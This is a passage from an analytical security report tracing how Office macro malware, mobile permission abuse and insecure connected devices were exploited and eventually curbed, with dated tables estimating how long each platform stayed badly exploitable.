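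All this fits Bontchev's prediction about warnings, but the seven-year delay needs explaining. Part of the delay came from the time new versions of Office took to spread. For a while, attackers also had a better method, which was to use bugs in Office that ran their code as soon as the victim opened a document. Vendors could patch those bugs, however, and Office 2010 made them harder to use by opening risky documents in a restricted mode called Protected View. Check Point Research adds that by about 2012 most people had heard many times not to run programs that came by email. The restored prompt, with its button for enabling macros, had made a second wave possible, but criminals returned to macros only when their other options got worse.

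Detection did not stop the second wave. From early 2015, Check Point Research searched for documents that asked readers to enable macros, and it collected hundreds of thousands. When the researchers found them, many went undetected by every antivirus engine on the scanning service VirusTotal. When the researchers used text recognition to read instructions that appeared as images in the documents, attackers altered the images so that people could still read them but the software could not.

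Microsoft's *New feature in Office 2016 can block macros and help prevent infection* reported in 2016 that 98% of threats aimed at Office used macros. It based this figure on attacks that the company's email protection service detected at business customers, whether or not they caused an infection. The figure shows that attackers who targeted Office had largely stopped exploiting bugs and instead relied on persuading people to click.

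The same announcement introduced a setting that let administrators block macros in files from the internet. Users could not override the block from within the document. But for six years, the block applied only where an administrator had switched it on.

### The block of 2022

Microsoft announced in February 2022 that it would block such macros by default. Thurrott quotes its reasoning, which was that a notification bar warned users about macros, but they could still enable them by clicking a button. Bontchev had written something close to this sixteen years earlier.

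The block depends on the Mark of the Web, a tag that Windows attaches to files from the internet, including email attachments. When someone opens a tagged document containing macros, Office displays a red banner with a "Learn More" button but no button to enable the macros. The user can still lift the block by ticking "Unblock" in the file's properties. Office makes exceptions for trusted folders and trusted signatures, and Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* says the change applies only to Windows.

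This block notifies users, through a banner, that the document contains macros. If it worked, Bontchev was wrong to think that a block must be silent, and removing the button that made macros easy to enable may be enough.

It appeared to work. Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* reports that the use of macros in email attacks fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. The numbers are small because Proofpoint, a security company, counted only campaigns that its researchers had analysed by hand. For VBA macros alone, Computer Weekly reports just under 70 campaigns in October and just over 21 in June.

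Most of this fall came before the block. Microsoft released a preview in April but began the rollout to its main group of subscribers only on 27 July, after the period Proofpoint measured had ended. The Record's *Hacker use of Microsoft macros plummeted after default block* (2022) describes how, in between, Microsoft briefly withdrew the change after customers complained, then reinstated it. Some business customers waited until January 2023.

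Criminals probably moved early because they knew the block was coming. An Irish government advisory from June 2022 supports this, attributing new ways of delivering malware to the changes in how Office handled macros (NCSC Ireland, 2022). Microsoft had also announced in October 2021 that it would disable an older kind of Excel macro, which accounts for part of the fall. A few large gangs could also move Proofpoint's figures by themselves. In March 2022, for example, the use of Excel macros jumped, probably because the group behind the Emotet malware was unusually busy.

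The fall continued into 2023, which makes it more convincing. Computer Weekly reported that year that Proofpoint had hardly seen a macro in any 2023 campaign. IBM measured a 93% drop from the year before in spam carrying documents with VBA macros, and almost no activity after late March 2023.

Macros made up less than 1% of the email threats that Microsoft detected in March 2026. Microsoft no longer publishes a separate figure for macros, but malicious payloads accounted for 13% of those threats, and traditional malware of all kinds, including macros, for at most 6% of the payloads. Malware's share of payloads was still only 4–6% in the second quarter, according to Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026). Nearly all the other payloads were designed to steal passwords.

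### Where the attackers went

Attackers partly replaced macros with other types of file. Proofpoint saw macro campaigns fall by two thirds while campaigns using Windows shortcut files rose by 1,675%. A shortcut normally opens a program, but an attacker can make it run a harmful command. Campaigns using ISO files, which are copies of whole disks, rose by more than 150%. Windows tagged an ISO file as coming from the internet but did not always tag the document inside, and the new macro block did not apply to untagged documents.

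This is displacement, in which attackers move to another route when one closes. Its size is hard to judge from percentages alone, since a rise of 1,675% could mean an increase from 4 campaigns to 71. Proofpoint's combined figure for containers and shortcuts, a rise of nearly 175%, is a better guide, but it still counts campaigns rather than victims, so it can't show whether the new methods did as much harm as the old one.

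Data from a second company, Sophos, are less clear. In *Are threat actors turning to archives and disk images*, Wixey found that detections of the main Office formats fell between April and September 2022, while detections of disk images rose. Detections of common archive formats such as ZIP hardly changed until they spiked in September. Wixey wrote that it was hard to say whether attackers were using archives to make up for the loss of macros.

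Attackers could no longer send much the same kind of document for years, as they had before. By 2023 they were constantly switching methods, and Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* found no single reliable technique that all of them had adopted. Experimenting takes time and money, and small-time criminals have little of either.

Many attackers eventually settled on something close to the old trick of persuading users to run malicious code themselves. In a ClickFix attack, a web page pretends to check that the visitor is human and asks them to copy a command and run it on their own computer. This became the most common way for attackers to gain initial access, according to SC Media's summary of Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2025*. Running a pasted command takes more effort than clicking "Enable Content", but people still do it when they believe they are following a normal procedure. Extra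 steps alone therefore don't protect them, and the 2022 block ended only one way of exploiting their trust.

### Five years or twenty-seven?

| Date | Macro malware |
|---|---|
| Described | 1995 (private demonstration in 1994) |
| Mass harm | 1999 |
| Structural fix | 1999, as an option in Office 2000 |
| Fix by default | 2001, undone in 2007, restored in 2022 |
| Declined | from 2000, and again by 2023 |

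Word already had millions of users when Concept appeared in 1995, so that year can also serve as the date of mass adoption. The problem then kept getting worse for about 5 years, until the first peak. Users waited about 27 years, until the 2022 block, for a default protection that has lasted.

Office was badly exploitable for about 21 of the 27 years, if the only safe years were those from about 2004 to 2009, when silent blocking was the usual default. Leaving out the whole lull in attacks, which Lagadec dates from 2004 to 2013, would give 17. But by about 2010 the prompt had returned to many computers, and the lures of 2014 would probably have worked on their users if anyone had tried them.

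## What reduced permission abuse on phones?

Permission abuse on phones fell most clearly where Google or Apple took an option away from apps. It fell less clearly where they left the decision to users, who tended to approve requests much as office workers had clicked through macro warnings. An app abuses permissions when it takes more access than its task needs, like an alarm clock that reads your location, or when it uses access you granted to harm you, like a game that sends texts to a premium-rate number.

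### How a phone limits an app

On a traditional personal computer, a program can usually do anything the person who started it can do, so a game can open that person's letters and tax records. A phone runs each app in a sandbox, a closed-off area with its own files. *Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2011) describes how early Android treated every app as potentially buggy or malicious and let it open only its own files by default. The app needed a permission to reach anything else.

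1. The developer listed the permissions the app wanted. Android 2.2 had 134 of them, from changing the wallpaper to sending text messages.
2. The user saw the list during installation and could accept all of it or cancel.
3. Whenever the app tried to use something protected, such as the contact list, the operating system checked for the permission. The check ran outside the app's sandbox, so a malicious app could not simply leave it out.

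Phones also differ from personal computers in that most people install apps from a store run by the company that controls the operating system. That company can refuse an app or remove it later. Apple had to approve every app before release. According to *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012), Google did not review or restrict Android apps in the early years and relied on users to judge the list of permissions.

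### The list that few people read

In the 2011 study, Felt and colleagues tested whether developers requested only the permissions their apps needed. They built a tool that compared the permissions an app requested with those its code could use. Of 900 apps downloaded in October 2010, the tool flagged 323 (35.8%) for requesting unnecessary permissions. It also flagged 18 apps in a separate sample of 40, and the researchers confirmed by hand that 17 of those 18 had unnecessary permissions.

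Most of the unnecessary permission requests seemed to come from developers' confusion. Among the apps that the tool could fully analyse, 56% of those with unnecessary permissions had just one, and only 6% had more than four. Google's documentation gave the permission requirements for 78 functions, while the researchers found 1,259 functions that required permissions. Of the apps that needlessly requested camera permission, 81% only opened the phone's own camera app, which already had it. Developers also had a reason to request too many permissions at the start, because an update that requested more would not install automatically.

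Honest mistakes still did harm because they led people to ignore the permission list. Users saw permission warnings for about 90% of apps. In the 2012 study, Felt and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online, and only 17.5% said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app. The researchers also watched in person as 25 other users installed a coupon app. Of the 24 whose behaviour they could count, 4 looked at the permissions and 10 did not know the list existed.

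Fewer people understood the permissions than paid attention to them. Only 8 of 302 respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions allowed. Still, a fifth of the people interviewed could describe a time when they had cancelled an installation because of the permission list. The researchers hoped that these users might warn others through reviews.

### Asking at the moment of use

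iPhones already prompted users for permission when an app first tried to access data such as location or contacts. Android 6 adopted the same approach in October 2015. Android users could now refuse one permission and keep the app, or withdraw a permission later.

Shortly before that, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, had measured what apps did with their access. They gave 36 people modified Android phones to use as their own for a week. The phones logged 27 million requests for protected resources, or more than 100,000 per person per day. About 75% of the requests came when the user had no visible sign that the app was running, usually with the screen off.

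At the end of the week, the researchers showed participants screenshots from moments when an app had used a sensitive permission. Thirty of the 36 would have blocked at least one request, and together they would have blocked 149 of 423 (35%). In about half of those cases, they thought the access had nothing to do with the app's function. These were hypothetical choices, and people might block less if doing so stopped an app from working. Wijesekera and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that withheld data from apps or gave them fake data. A third of the apps tested lost some function.

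The study also showed why prompts could not solve the problem alone. Apps requested sensitive permissions 213 times an hour per person, too often to ask the user each time. Asking only once doesn't work well either, because the user's answer may change with the circumstances. Someone who lets an app access their location while using it may object when it does so again at night. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017) tested software that predicted a user's answer from the context, including which app was on screen. The software made about a quarter as many errors as asking at first use.

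Google and Apple let users limit the access they gave apps. People could allow access once or only while using the app, and could share an approximate location instead of an exact one. These options help people who choose them, but there is little public evidence on how much they reduced abuse.

The new prompts also took years to reach every app. An app built for an older version of Android could still get all its permissions at installation, even on a new phone. Google closed most of this gap on 1 November 2018, when it began requiring updates to existing apps to target Android 8 or later, as it already did for new apps (Google, 2018).

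Users still understood permissions poorly. *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?* (2021) drew on the settings of 4,636 Android users and a survey of 1,559 people. Only 6.1% could correctly work out what permissions covered from the information the phone gave them. Denial rates also differed by gender, with women denying permissions twice as often as men in *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues, 2017).

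### Apps that ignored a refusal

A permission prompt is useful only if the system enforces the user's answer. In *50 Ways to Leak Your Data*, Reardon, Feal and colleagues (2019) ran 88,113 apps from the US Google Play store and checked whether any of them sent out data it had no permission to read.

| Data obtained | Apps observed sending it without permission | Apps containing the code to obtain it |
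|---|---|---|
| IMEI, a permanent number that identifies the phone | 13 | 159 |
| Phone's network hardware address | 42 | 12,408 |
| Wi-Fi router's hardware address, which can reveal location | 5 | 355 |
| Exact location, from data stored in photos | 1 | 1 |

The second column is a minimum, because the researchers operated the apps with random taps that would not have triggered every function. The third column overstates the problem, because only 748 of the 12,408 apps lacked the relevant permission. The researchers therefore caught at most 61 apps, fewer than one in a thousand, but some of the responsible code was in very popular products.

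Most of that code came from libraries, the ready-made components that developers add for advertising, maps or statistics. A library inherits every permission of the app that contains it. A mapping library from the Chinese company Baidu saved the IMEI in a hidden file whenever it was part of an app that could read the number. Other apps with the same library could then read the file. Twenty apps, with at least 700 million installations between them, could get the number only this way. A library from the advertising company OpenX first requested the router's address in the approved way. If the system refused, the library read the address from an unprotected file.

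Reardon and colleagues point out that Android had changed when it asked users for permission but had left how it enforced their answers largely unchanged. They reported the flaws to Google, which paid them a reward. Android 10, released a month after they presented the paper, no longer let ordinary apps read the IMEI or ask users for permission to read it.

### When the platform owner removes the option

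The best-measured remedy was a Google rule restricting which apps could read call logs and text messages. In October 2018, Google announced that only the app a user had chosen as the default for calls or texts could ask for this access. It later began removing apps that broke the rule, as 9to5Google reported in *Google removing Play Store apps that violate SMS, Call Log permission rules*. Ahn (2020) reported in *How we fought bad apps and malicious developers in 2019* that the number of apps with this access fell by 98% as a result, and that the remaining 2% needed it for their core function.

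None of the studies of prompts found an effect that large. However, the 98% figure is Google's own, and it counts apps instead of people harmed. Many of the apps that lost access had probably never misused it, given how many unnecessary requests in 2010 came from confused developers, so abuse may not have fallen by 98%. The rule still protected people from apps that might have turned malicious later, though it made things harder for developers with legitimate but unusual uses for text messages.

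Apple's tracking prompt, introduced in April 2021, combines the two approaches. An app must ask before it tracks someone across other companies' apps and websites. The user decides, and the system withholds the phone's advertising identifier unless they agree. Meta told investors in early 2022 that the change would cost it billions of dollars in revenue. That shows a large effect on advertising, but lost revenue is a poor measure of privacy. Apple's rules also forbid libraries from switching to another way of recognising the phone, as some Android libraries had done, but the prompt cannot prevent them from doing so.

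| Change | Year | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Permission requested at time of use | 2015 on Android | user |
| Access to texts and call logs limited to default apps | 2018–2019 on Android | Google |
| One-time access | 2019 on iPhones, 2020 on Android | user |
| Approximate location | 2020 on iPhones, 2021 on Android | user |
| Permissions withdrawn from unused apps | 2020 on Android | Google, unless the user overrides it |
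| Tracking prompt | 2021 on iPhones | user, with no identifier shared by default |

The companies can impose such rules because they control the stores. Google did not review apps in 2011, but it says it now runs more than 10,000 safety checks on each one. It also says that in 2025 it kept over 1.75 million rule-breaking apps out of the store, banned more than 80,000 developer accounts, and prevented over 255,000 apps from getting excessive access to sensitive data (Google, 2026).

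These totals measure enforcement, so they may not track the amount of abuse. Google blocked 1.75 million apps, down from 2.36 million in 2024 and 2.28 million in 2023, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *Google blocked 1.75 million policy-violating apps and banned 80,000 developers*. Google says its checks discourage criminals from trying, which would explain the fall. The number would also fall if Google's review process missed more bad apps.

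Apple, by contrast, rejected more app submissions in 2025 than in 2024, but a smaller share of the total. *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (Apple, 2026) reports that Apple rejected over 2 million of 9.1 million submissions in 2025, or about 22%, including more than 443,000 for privacy violations. In 2024, it rejected 1.9 million of 7.7 million, or about 25% (Apple, 2025).

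App review also misses some harmful apps, though Apple can remove them from its store once it finds them. In 2025 it removed nearly 59,000 apps that had posed as something harmless, such as a puzzle or calculator, before changing into tools for financial fraud.

### Banking malware from outside the store

Android also lets people install apps from websites and messages (sideloading). Criminals use this route to avoid the store's checks, then ask for access to Android's accessibility service. Google cannot easily abolish this permission because it exists for people who need help using a screen. IntelFusions' *Android trojan runs the fraud from your own phone* (2026) explains that an app with this access can read the screen, see which app is open, act for the user and draw over other apps. A malicious app can therefore operate a banking app as the owner would, without breaking into the banking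 app's sandbox.

*An Android trojan in fake short-drama apps and online banking theft* (2026) describes a recent case in Taiwan. An app that claimed to show short video dramas spread through links outside the official stores. When the user opened it, it displayed a fake Google Play update and asked to set up a network connection, which police said was meant to block the phone's built-in security checks. It then installed a second program with no icon, which kept showing instructions for turning on accessibility access. With that access, the program could record passwords, read and delete text messages, and let criminals control the phone remotely.

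Between September and 21 November 2026, a police hotline received more than 100 reports of money missing from online bank accounts, totaling over NT$17.42 million (roughly half a million US dollars). The police found the fake app on some victims' phones. In other cases, somebody had logged in from an unknown device, so the malware may not have caused all the losses.

Criminals are still developing such programs. *Updated ToxicPanda Variant Targets 140+ Banking and Crypto Apps* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that a new version of ToxicPanda targets more than 140 banking and cryptocurrency apps. It makes transfers from the victim's own phone, so the bank sees a familiar device and location. *Rokarolla Trojan Combines Banking Fraud With Device Surveillance* (Mascellino, 2026) describes another program that blocks fraud alerts. *New Android malware uses AI to steal bank logins and PINs* (Arntz, 2026)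 and *RemControl Banking Trojan Gives Attackers Remote Control* (Coker, 2026) cover two more that appeared in September. These reports show that criminals still find the method worthwhile, but not how often it succeeds.

Google also restricts apps installed from outside its store. Android's built-in scanner, Play Protect, now automatically blocks some of these apps if they request permissions that criminals often use for fraud. After a trial in Singapore, Google extended this protection to 185 markets and more than 2.8 billion devices. Google says it blocked 266 million attempts to install 872,000 different apps in 2025. Users can't switch the scanner off during a phone call, because scammers used to talk people into doing so. Google also plans to verify the identity of developers who distribute apps outside the store, so that a banned criminal cannot easily return under another name.

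### Has permission abuse ended?

| Date | Permission abuse on phones |
|---|---|
| Described | 2010–2011 |
| Mass harm | about 2011 |
| Structural fix | 2015 |
| Fix by default | 2018–2019 |
| Declined | about 2020 for apps from official stores (range 2019–2021) |

Android users had downloaded more than six billion apps by July 2011, so 2010 is a reasonable date for mass adoption. The date of mass harm is less certain because no single outbreak marks the start, but by 2011 researchers had found malware in Google's own store, and some Android malware made money by sending premium-rate texts. Android had a sandbox from the beginning, but it didn't stop apps from requesting more permissions than they needed. The structural fix therefore dates from 2015, when Android users could first refuse individual permissions. It became the default in 2018 and 2019, when Google required developers to adopt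 the new prompts and restricted access to texts and call logs.

On these dates, phones were badly exploitable for about 10 years after mass adoption (range 9 to 11). The end date is a judgement based on when the main restrictions arrived, because nobody has measured the abuse of every permission over the whole period. The evidence is strongest for texts and call logs. Location is harder to judge, since an app can still misuse access that its user willingly granted.

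Ten years is the better estimate. The main reason to doubt that the period has ended is banking malware, but the victim in the Taiwanese case had to install an app from outside the store, accept a suspicious connection and then turn on accessibility access, whereas an Office user in 2014 had to click only one button. About a hundred reports in under three months, in a country of 23 million people, also suggest that attackers do not succeed reliably against typical phones, though many victims may never have called the hotline. If accessibility malware does meet the definition, the period has not ended and has lasted at least 16 years.

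## Why have connected devices stayed insecure?

Connected devices have stayed insecure mainly because their makers gain little from fixing them and their owners keep them for years. Google and Apple could change the rules for nearly every phone app, but no company has that control over cameras, routers and television boxes, which thousands of makers sell with their own software. Yet the first fix was simpler than in any of the other three cases, since makers only had to give each device its own password.

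### The economics of a cheap camera

The Internet of Things (IoT) consists of everyday objects that contain a computer and a network connection. Imagine a security camera that costs $40 and lasts ten years. The maker puts the same software on every unit, with the same administrator name and password. It also leaves Telnet running. This old service lets people control a computer remotely by typing commands. The buyer watches the video through a phone app and may never learn that Telnet exists. The camera can't download new software, so any flaw it is sold with remains until the owner throws it away.

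Anyone who knows the password can log in to any of these cameras that is reachable from the internet. Attackers collect them into a botnet, a group of hijacked machines that follow one operator's commands. They usually use it for a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which the machines all send traffic to one target until it can no longer serve its real users. The owner of a hijacked camera notices nothing because the camera keeps filming.

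Buyers cannot tell a secure camera from an insecure one, so the cheaper one sells. The maker earns nothing after the sale, so updates only add to its costs. Suppose ten years of updates for a model cost $400,000 and the maker sells 200,000 cameras. Updates then add $2 to the cost of each camera, and a rival that skips them can charge $2 less. When hacked cameras are used to attack a website, most of the harm falls on the website's owners and users, who have no contract with the maker or the camera's owner. Economists call this an externality. A company with an SQL injection flaw had more reason to fix it, because it risked losing its own data.

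### Mirai and its 62 logins

Attackers were exploiting default passwords before 2016. The Carna botnet had taken over about 420,000 devices this way by 2012, and the BASHLITE malware family used a short list of common usernames and passwords. The Mirai botnet, which appeared in August 2016, made the problem famous. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) reconstructs how it spread.

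1. An infected device contacted random internet addresses until one answered on Telnet.
2. It tried ten logins, picked at random from a list of 62 pairs of names and passwords.
3. If one worked, it sent the address and the login to a server that belonged to the operator.
4. A second server logged in and installed Mirai. The new device then began its own search and waited for orders to attack.

If Mirai was equally likely to try each login on its list, a device using one of them had an 84% chance (52/62) of surviving one attack and about a 17% chance of surviving ten. Restarting the device removed Mirai but didn't change the password, so the next attack could infect it again.

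Mirai infected about 11,000 devices in its first ten minutes and 64,500 in its first 20 hours. It held steady at 200,000 to 300,000 devices in September 2016 and peaked at about 600,000 at the end of November, only after an operator added an attack on a software flaw in home routers. The list of passwords was therefore enough to infect the first few hundred thousand devices, but not enough to reach the peak.

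These figures are unusually reliable for a botnet. The researchers monitored 4.7 million internet addresses on a "network telescope", which records traffic from devices searching the internet at random. Because Mirai's author took a shortcut, its probes carried a recognisable number that would occur by chance in only about one in four billion packets. The telescope recorded 116 billion such probes from 55.4 million addresses. Home devices often change address, so counting addresses would have given a total about 90 times the true peak. The researchers instead counted how many devices were searching at the start of each hour.

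On 21 September 2016, Mirai hit the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs with 623 gigabits of traffic per second. A month later it attacked Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, and disrupted access to Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter. Antonakakis and colleagues think the attacker was probably targeting gaming services such as PlayStation's and hit Dyn's other customers by accident. They recorded 15,194 Mirai attacks over five months.

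The owners of the infected devices and the victims of the attacks mostly lived in different countries. Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam had 41.5% of the infected devices, while half of the targets were in the United States. American regulators had no authority over cameras in Colombia, and Colombian buyers had little reason to pay more for secure devices to protect American websites.

Mirai had shrunk to about 100,000 devices by late February 2017, partly because Deutsche Telekom updated its customers' routers soon after the November attack. It could do this centrally, as AI companies can with their models. Infections on Telefónica Colombia's network fell by 98.5%, which suggests that some internet providers stepped in too. None of this required the makers of the original cameras to repair them. Mirai's author had published its source code at the end of September, and by February the researchers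 could distinguish 33 separate groups of control servers.

### What people had at home

*All Things Considered* (Kumar, Shen and colleagues, 2019) examined devices in people's homes. The antivirus company Avast supplied summary data from a tool that lets customers check their own networks. In December 2018, customers scanned 83 million devices in 15.5 million homes. The tool tried about 200 common logins on the services it recognised.

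Very few devices were still open to the original Mirai attack. Only 7.1% of connected devices offered Telnet, and about 0.2% of home routers offered it with a weak password. But about a fifth of the weak Telnet logins still used one of two factory passwords, for a video recorder and a camera, that were on Mirai's published list.

Weak passwords were much more common on the web pages owners use to manage their routers. About 30% of routers from TP-Link, the most popular maker, had a weak password there, and the username and password were nearly always both "admin". The true share may be higher, because the tool could check only two thirds of TP-Link's routers. In North America, 16.8% of TP-Link's routers had a weak password, compared with 48.9% in Eastern Europe. This gap existed before any of the laws discussed below applied.

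Most of these pages could be reached only from inside the home, as just 3.4% of routers exposed one to the whole internet. This protected people as long as attackers stayed off the home network. The sample was probably safer than average, because the tool warned customers about problems and some would have fixed them.

The 83 million devices came from 14,300 makers, but 100 of those makers produced 90% of the devices, so a regulator could reach most devices through those companies. The other makers still accounted for about eight million devices in this sample alone, far more than enough to build a botnet.

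### From 600,000 devices to three million

Botnet attacks have grown since Mirai. In November 2025, an attack from the linked botnets Aisuru and Kimwolf reached 31.4 terabits per second, according to The Hacker News (2026). It lasted 35 seconds and was about 50 times the size of the 2016 attack on Krebs. The French hosting company OVH reported attacks of over 1 terabit per second that same year, according to Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*. It is fairer to compare the 2025 attack with Mirai's largest, which makes it about 30 times the size.

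The number of devices grew less than the attacks did. Faster home connections may explain some of the difference, and Aisuru also contains more powerful machines. Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet* (2025) lists virtual machines in public clouds among the botnet's machines, along with routers, firewalls and cameras.

Kimwolf showed that home routers no longer reliably keep attackers out. It spread through residential proxies, services that route customers' traffic through devices in people's homes so that it seems to come from an ordinary household. Some of these services also let customers contact other devices in the same home, and Kimwolf's operators used this to reach Android television boxes behind the router. *A Broken System Fueling Botnets*, a report by Synthient, a company that tracks proxy networks, estimates that Kimwolf infected more than two million devices. Synthient saw about 12 million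 IP addresses a week, so counting addresses would again have greatly overstated the number of infected devices.

Many of these boxes were insecure when they left the factory. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that a Synthient researcher bought several of the models most common in the botnet, and virtually all of them came with a debugging feature switched on that gives outsiders extensive control. Some also came with proxy software already installed. For those boxes, the insecurity was part of the business, because somebody was earning money from the buyer's internet connection.

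Attackers do not need much skill to use a botnet like Aisuru. Cloudflare (2025) says distributors rent out parts of it for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. Aisuru's attacks have also disrupted internet providers that were not the target.

On 19 March 2026, police in the United States, Canada and Germany disrupted four botnets, including Aisuru and Kimwolf. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) puts their combined size at more than three million devices, including hundreds of thousands in the United States. Police seized servers and internet domains, which cut the operators off from their botnets but left the devices as insecure as before.

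The results are hard to interpret. Cloudflare, which sells protection against these attacks, blocked 130 attacks of over 1 terabit per second in the first quarter of 2026 and 805 in the second, based on the totals in its first-half report (Cloudflare, 2026). The number fell to 251 in the third quarter. Cloudflare (2026) suggests the police action may explain this fall, but the larger rise before it also came after the action. Some of these attacks may also have come from other kinds of machines.

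New botnets soon appeared. Shadowserver's *Dysphoria Botnet Special Report* (2026) counted about 296,000 devices in the Dysphoria botnet in August, roughly as many as Mirai had gained through passwords alone. According to *Large-scale activity of “Dysphoria” botnet targeting IoT devices detected*, a notice on the website of Azerbaijan's computer emergency team, Dysphoria gets into devices through known software flaws and by guessing Telnet passwords, the method Mirai used ten years earlier.

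| Botnet | Date | Devices |
|---|---|---|
| Mirai, passwords only | September 2016 | 200,000–300,000 |
| Mirai at its peak | November 2016 | about 600,000 |
| Kimwolf | December 2025 | over 2 million |
| Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad | March 2026 | over 3 million |
| Dysphoria | August 2026 | about 296,000 |

### Laws against default passwords

Governments have tried to change the makers' incentives. In January 2017 the US Federal Trade Commission sued D-Link over poor security in its routers and cameras, and the company later agreed to run a security programme. But a lawsuit deals with one company at a time, so legislators began to write rules for all makers.

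| Law | Applies from | Passwords | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's connected-device law | January 2020 | unique to each device, or the user must set a new one before first use | no specific duty |
| Britain's product security law | April 2024 | no shared default passwords | maker must state how long updates will last |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | September 2026 for reporting, December 2027 in full | secure settings by default | free security updates, normally for at least five years |

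California's law requires reasonable security features on all connected devices, but its password rule covers only those that people can log in to from outside their local network. Only public officials can enforce the law, so the victim of a botnet cannot use it to sue a camera maker. Britain allows fines of up to £10 million or 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. The European law goes furthest because it also requires updates. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, including those in products sold before that date. The design requirements begin on 11 December 2027 and mostly do not apply to products sold before then.

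There is little good evidence that any of these laws has changed the devices on sale. The television boxes in Kimwolf are a bad sign, because people were still buying them with an open debugging feature years after California's law took effect. But they came from obscure makers, and Synthient found many of the infections in Vietnam, Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia, where none of the three laws applies. Large brands may have improved. A count of infected devices can't show whether the laws worked, because it mixes old products with new ones and regulated markets with unregulated ones.

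Repeating Kumar and colleagues' survey with only models that went on sale after 2020 would be a better test. The new survey would have to compare each region with its own earlier figures, because TP-Link's routers already differed widely between regions in 2018.

The laws also leave a gap. Antonakakis and colleagues called random passwords a first step and expected attackers to move on to software flaws, as Mirai's operators had already begun to do. Unique passwords cost almost nothing, but finding and repairing software flaws for ten years costs money every year, so the European requirement for updates is likely to matter more in the long run.

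### Waiting for old devices to disappear

Even a law that every maker obeys works slowly, because it applies only to new products. Suppose all devices sold before a certain date are insecure, all later ones are secure, and the total number in use stays the same. If every device lasts exactly ten years and sales are steady, half of the insecure ones are gone after five years and all of them after ten. If owners instead replace a random 10% of devices each year, a fraction 0.9ᵗ of the insecure ones remains after t years. Half are gone after about six and a half years, but 35% remain after ten years and 12% after twenty.

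Under the second assumption, if infections fell in proportion, three million infected devices would shrink to about one million after ten years, which is still more than Mirai had at its peak. A botnet can therefore stay dangerous long after the typical device has become safe.

Attackers still act as if old devices are in use. Evooo1Bot, a botnet that reuses Mirai's attack code, tries to exploit flaws with catalogue numbers dated from 2007 to 2025, according to an analysis by the security company Fortinet that ASCII.jp (2026) republished in Japanese. Trying an old flaw takes almost no effort, so this doesn't prove that many devices from 2007 survive. ThaiCERT's *AryStinger Botnet Malware Found Taking Over More Than 4,000 Older D-Link Routers* (2026) is firmer evidence that old devices remain in use, though the number of routers is small.

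If devices in the European Union take five to seven years to replace after December 2027, the typical device there would be safe between about 2033 and 2035. This estimate optimistically assumes both that makers comply from the first day and that buyers don't import devices from sellers who ignore the law.

### The five dates for connected devices

| Date | Connected devices |
|---|---|
| Described | by 2012 |
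| Mass harm | 2016 |
| Structural fix | known before mass adoption |
| Fix by default | required in California from 2020, Britain from 2024 and the EU from 2027, but not worldwide |
| Declined | not by 2026 |

The structural fix for the original weakness was to give each device a unique password and turn off remote login unless the owner needed it, which required no new technology. SQL injection also persisted for many years after a fix was available, but fixing it required thousands of programmers to learn to write queries differently. A camera maker could have protected every buyer by changing the factory settings, so most of the delay in securing connected devices came from weak incentives and slow replacement of old devices.

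Mass adoption of connected devices has no exact date because the category includes so many products. Kumar and colleagues wrote in 2019 that televisions, printers and cameras had been on home networks for more than a decade, and the Carna botnet found hundreds of thousands of open devices in 2012. If mass adoption came in about 2010, connected devices have been badly exploitable for at least 16 years (range 14 to 18) and still are.

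Connected devices fit the definition of "badly exploitable" less neatly than the other cases do. The definition refers to typical installations, and most of the home devices in the 2018 survey would have resisted a stranger who tried to log in from the internet, so one could argue that connected devices as a whole never met it. The 16 years apply to the cheap cameras, recorders, routers and television boxes that make up the botnets. Many of these are as up to date as they can be, because their makers offer no updates, and attackers of ordinary skill still take them over by the hundred thousand.

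## What base rate do the four histories give together?

In the four histories, a badly exploitable platform had roughly a 5% chance of becoming safe in any given year. At that rate, half of such platforms would still be badly exploitable 15 years after mass adoption. With only four cases, the true time for half to become safe could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 54 years. These estimates are original to this report, and readers who disagree with a date in the table below can change it and recalculate.

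### The dates side by side

| | SQL injection | XSS | Macro malware | Phone permissions | Connected devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass adoption | 1998 | 1998 | 1995 | 2010 | 2010 |
| Described | 1998 | 1998–2000 | 1995 | 2010–2011 | by 2012 |
| Mass harm | 2005–2009 | 2005 | 1999 | 2011 | 2016 |
| Structural fix | 2004 | 2010 | 1999 | 2015 | before 2010 |
| Fix by default | 2010 | 2010 | 2001, undone 2007, restored 2022 | 2018–2019 | **unfinished** |
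| Declined | 2015 | **unfinished** | 2000, again by 2023 | 2020 | **unfinished** |

Statisticians call an unfinished case, which gives only a minimum duration, censored.

For SQL injection and connected devices, the structural fix existed before mass harm began, so most of the delay came from getting people to use it.

The length of each history depends on what counts as its end, so the next table gives the years from mass adoption to three possible end points. A plus sign marks unfinished cases. "First sustained decline" means the year when attacks began a fall that lasted for years.

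| End point | SQL injection | XSS | Macro malware | Phone permissions | Connected devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sustained decline | 12 | 28+ | 5 | 9 | 16+ |
| Fix by default | 12 | 12 | 27 | 9 | 16+ |
| No longer badly exploitable | 17 | 28+ | 21 | 10 | 16+ |

The estimate for macro malware varies most, from 5 to 27 years. The 21 years in the bottom row exclude the safe years from about 2004 to 2009. For phones, the first decline dates from 2019, when Google's limits on access to texts and call logs took effect.

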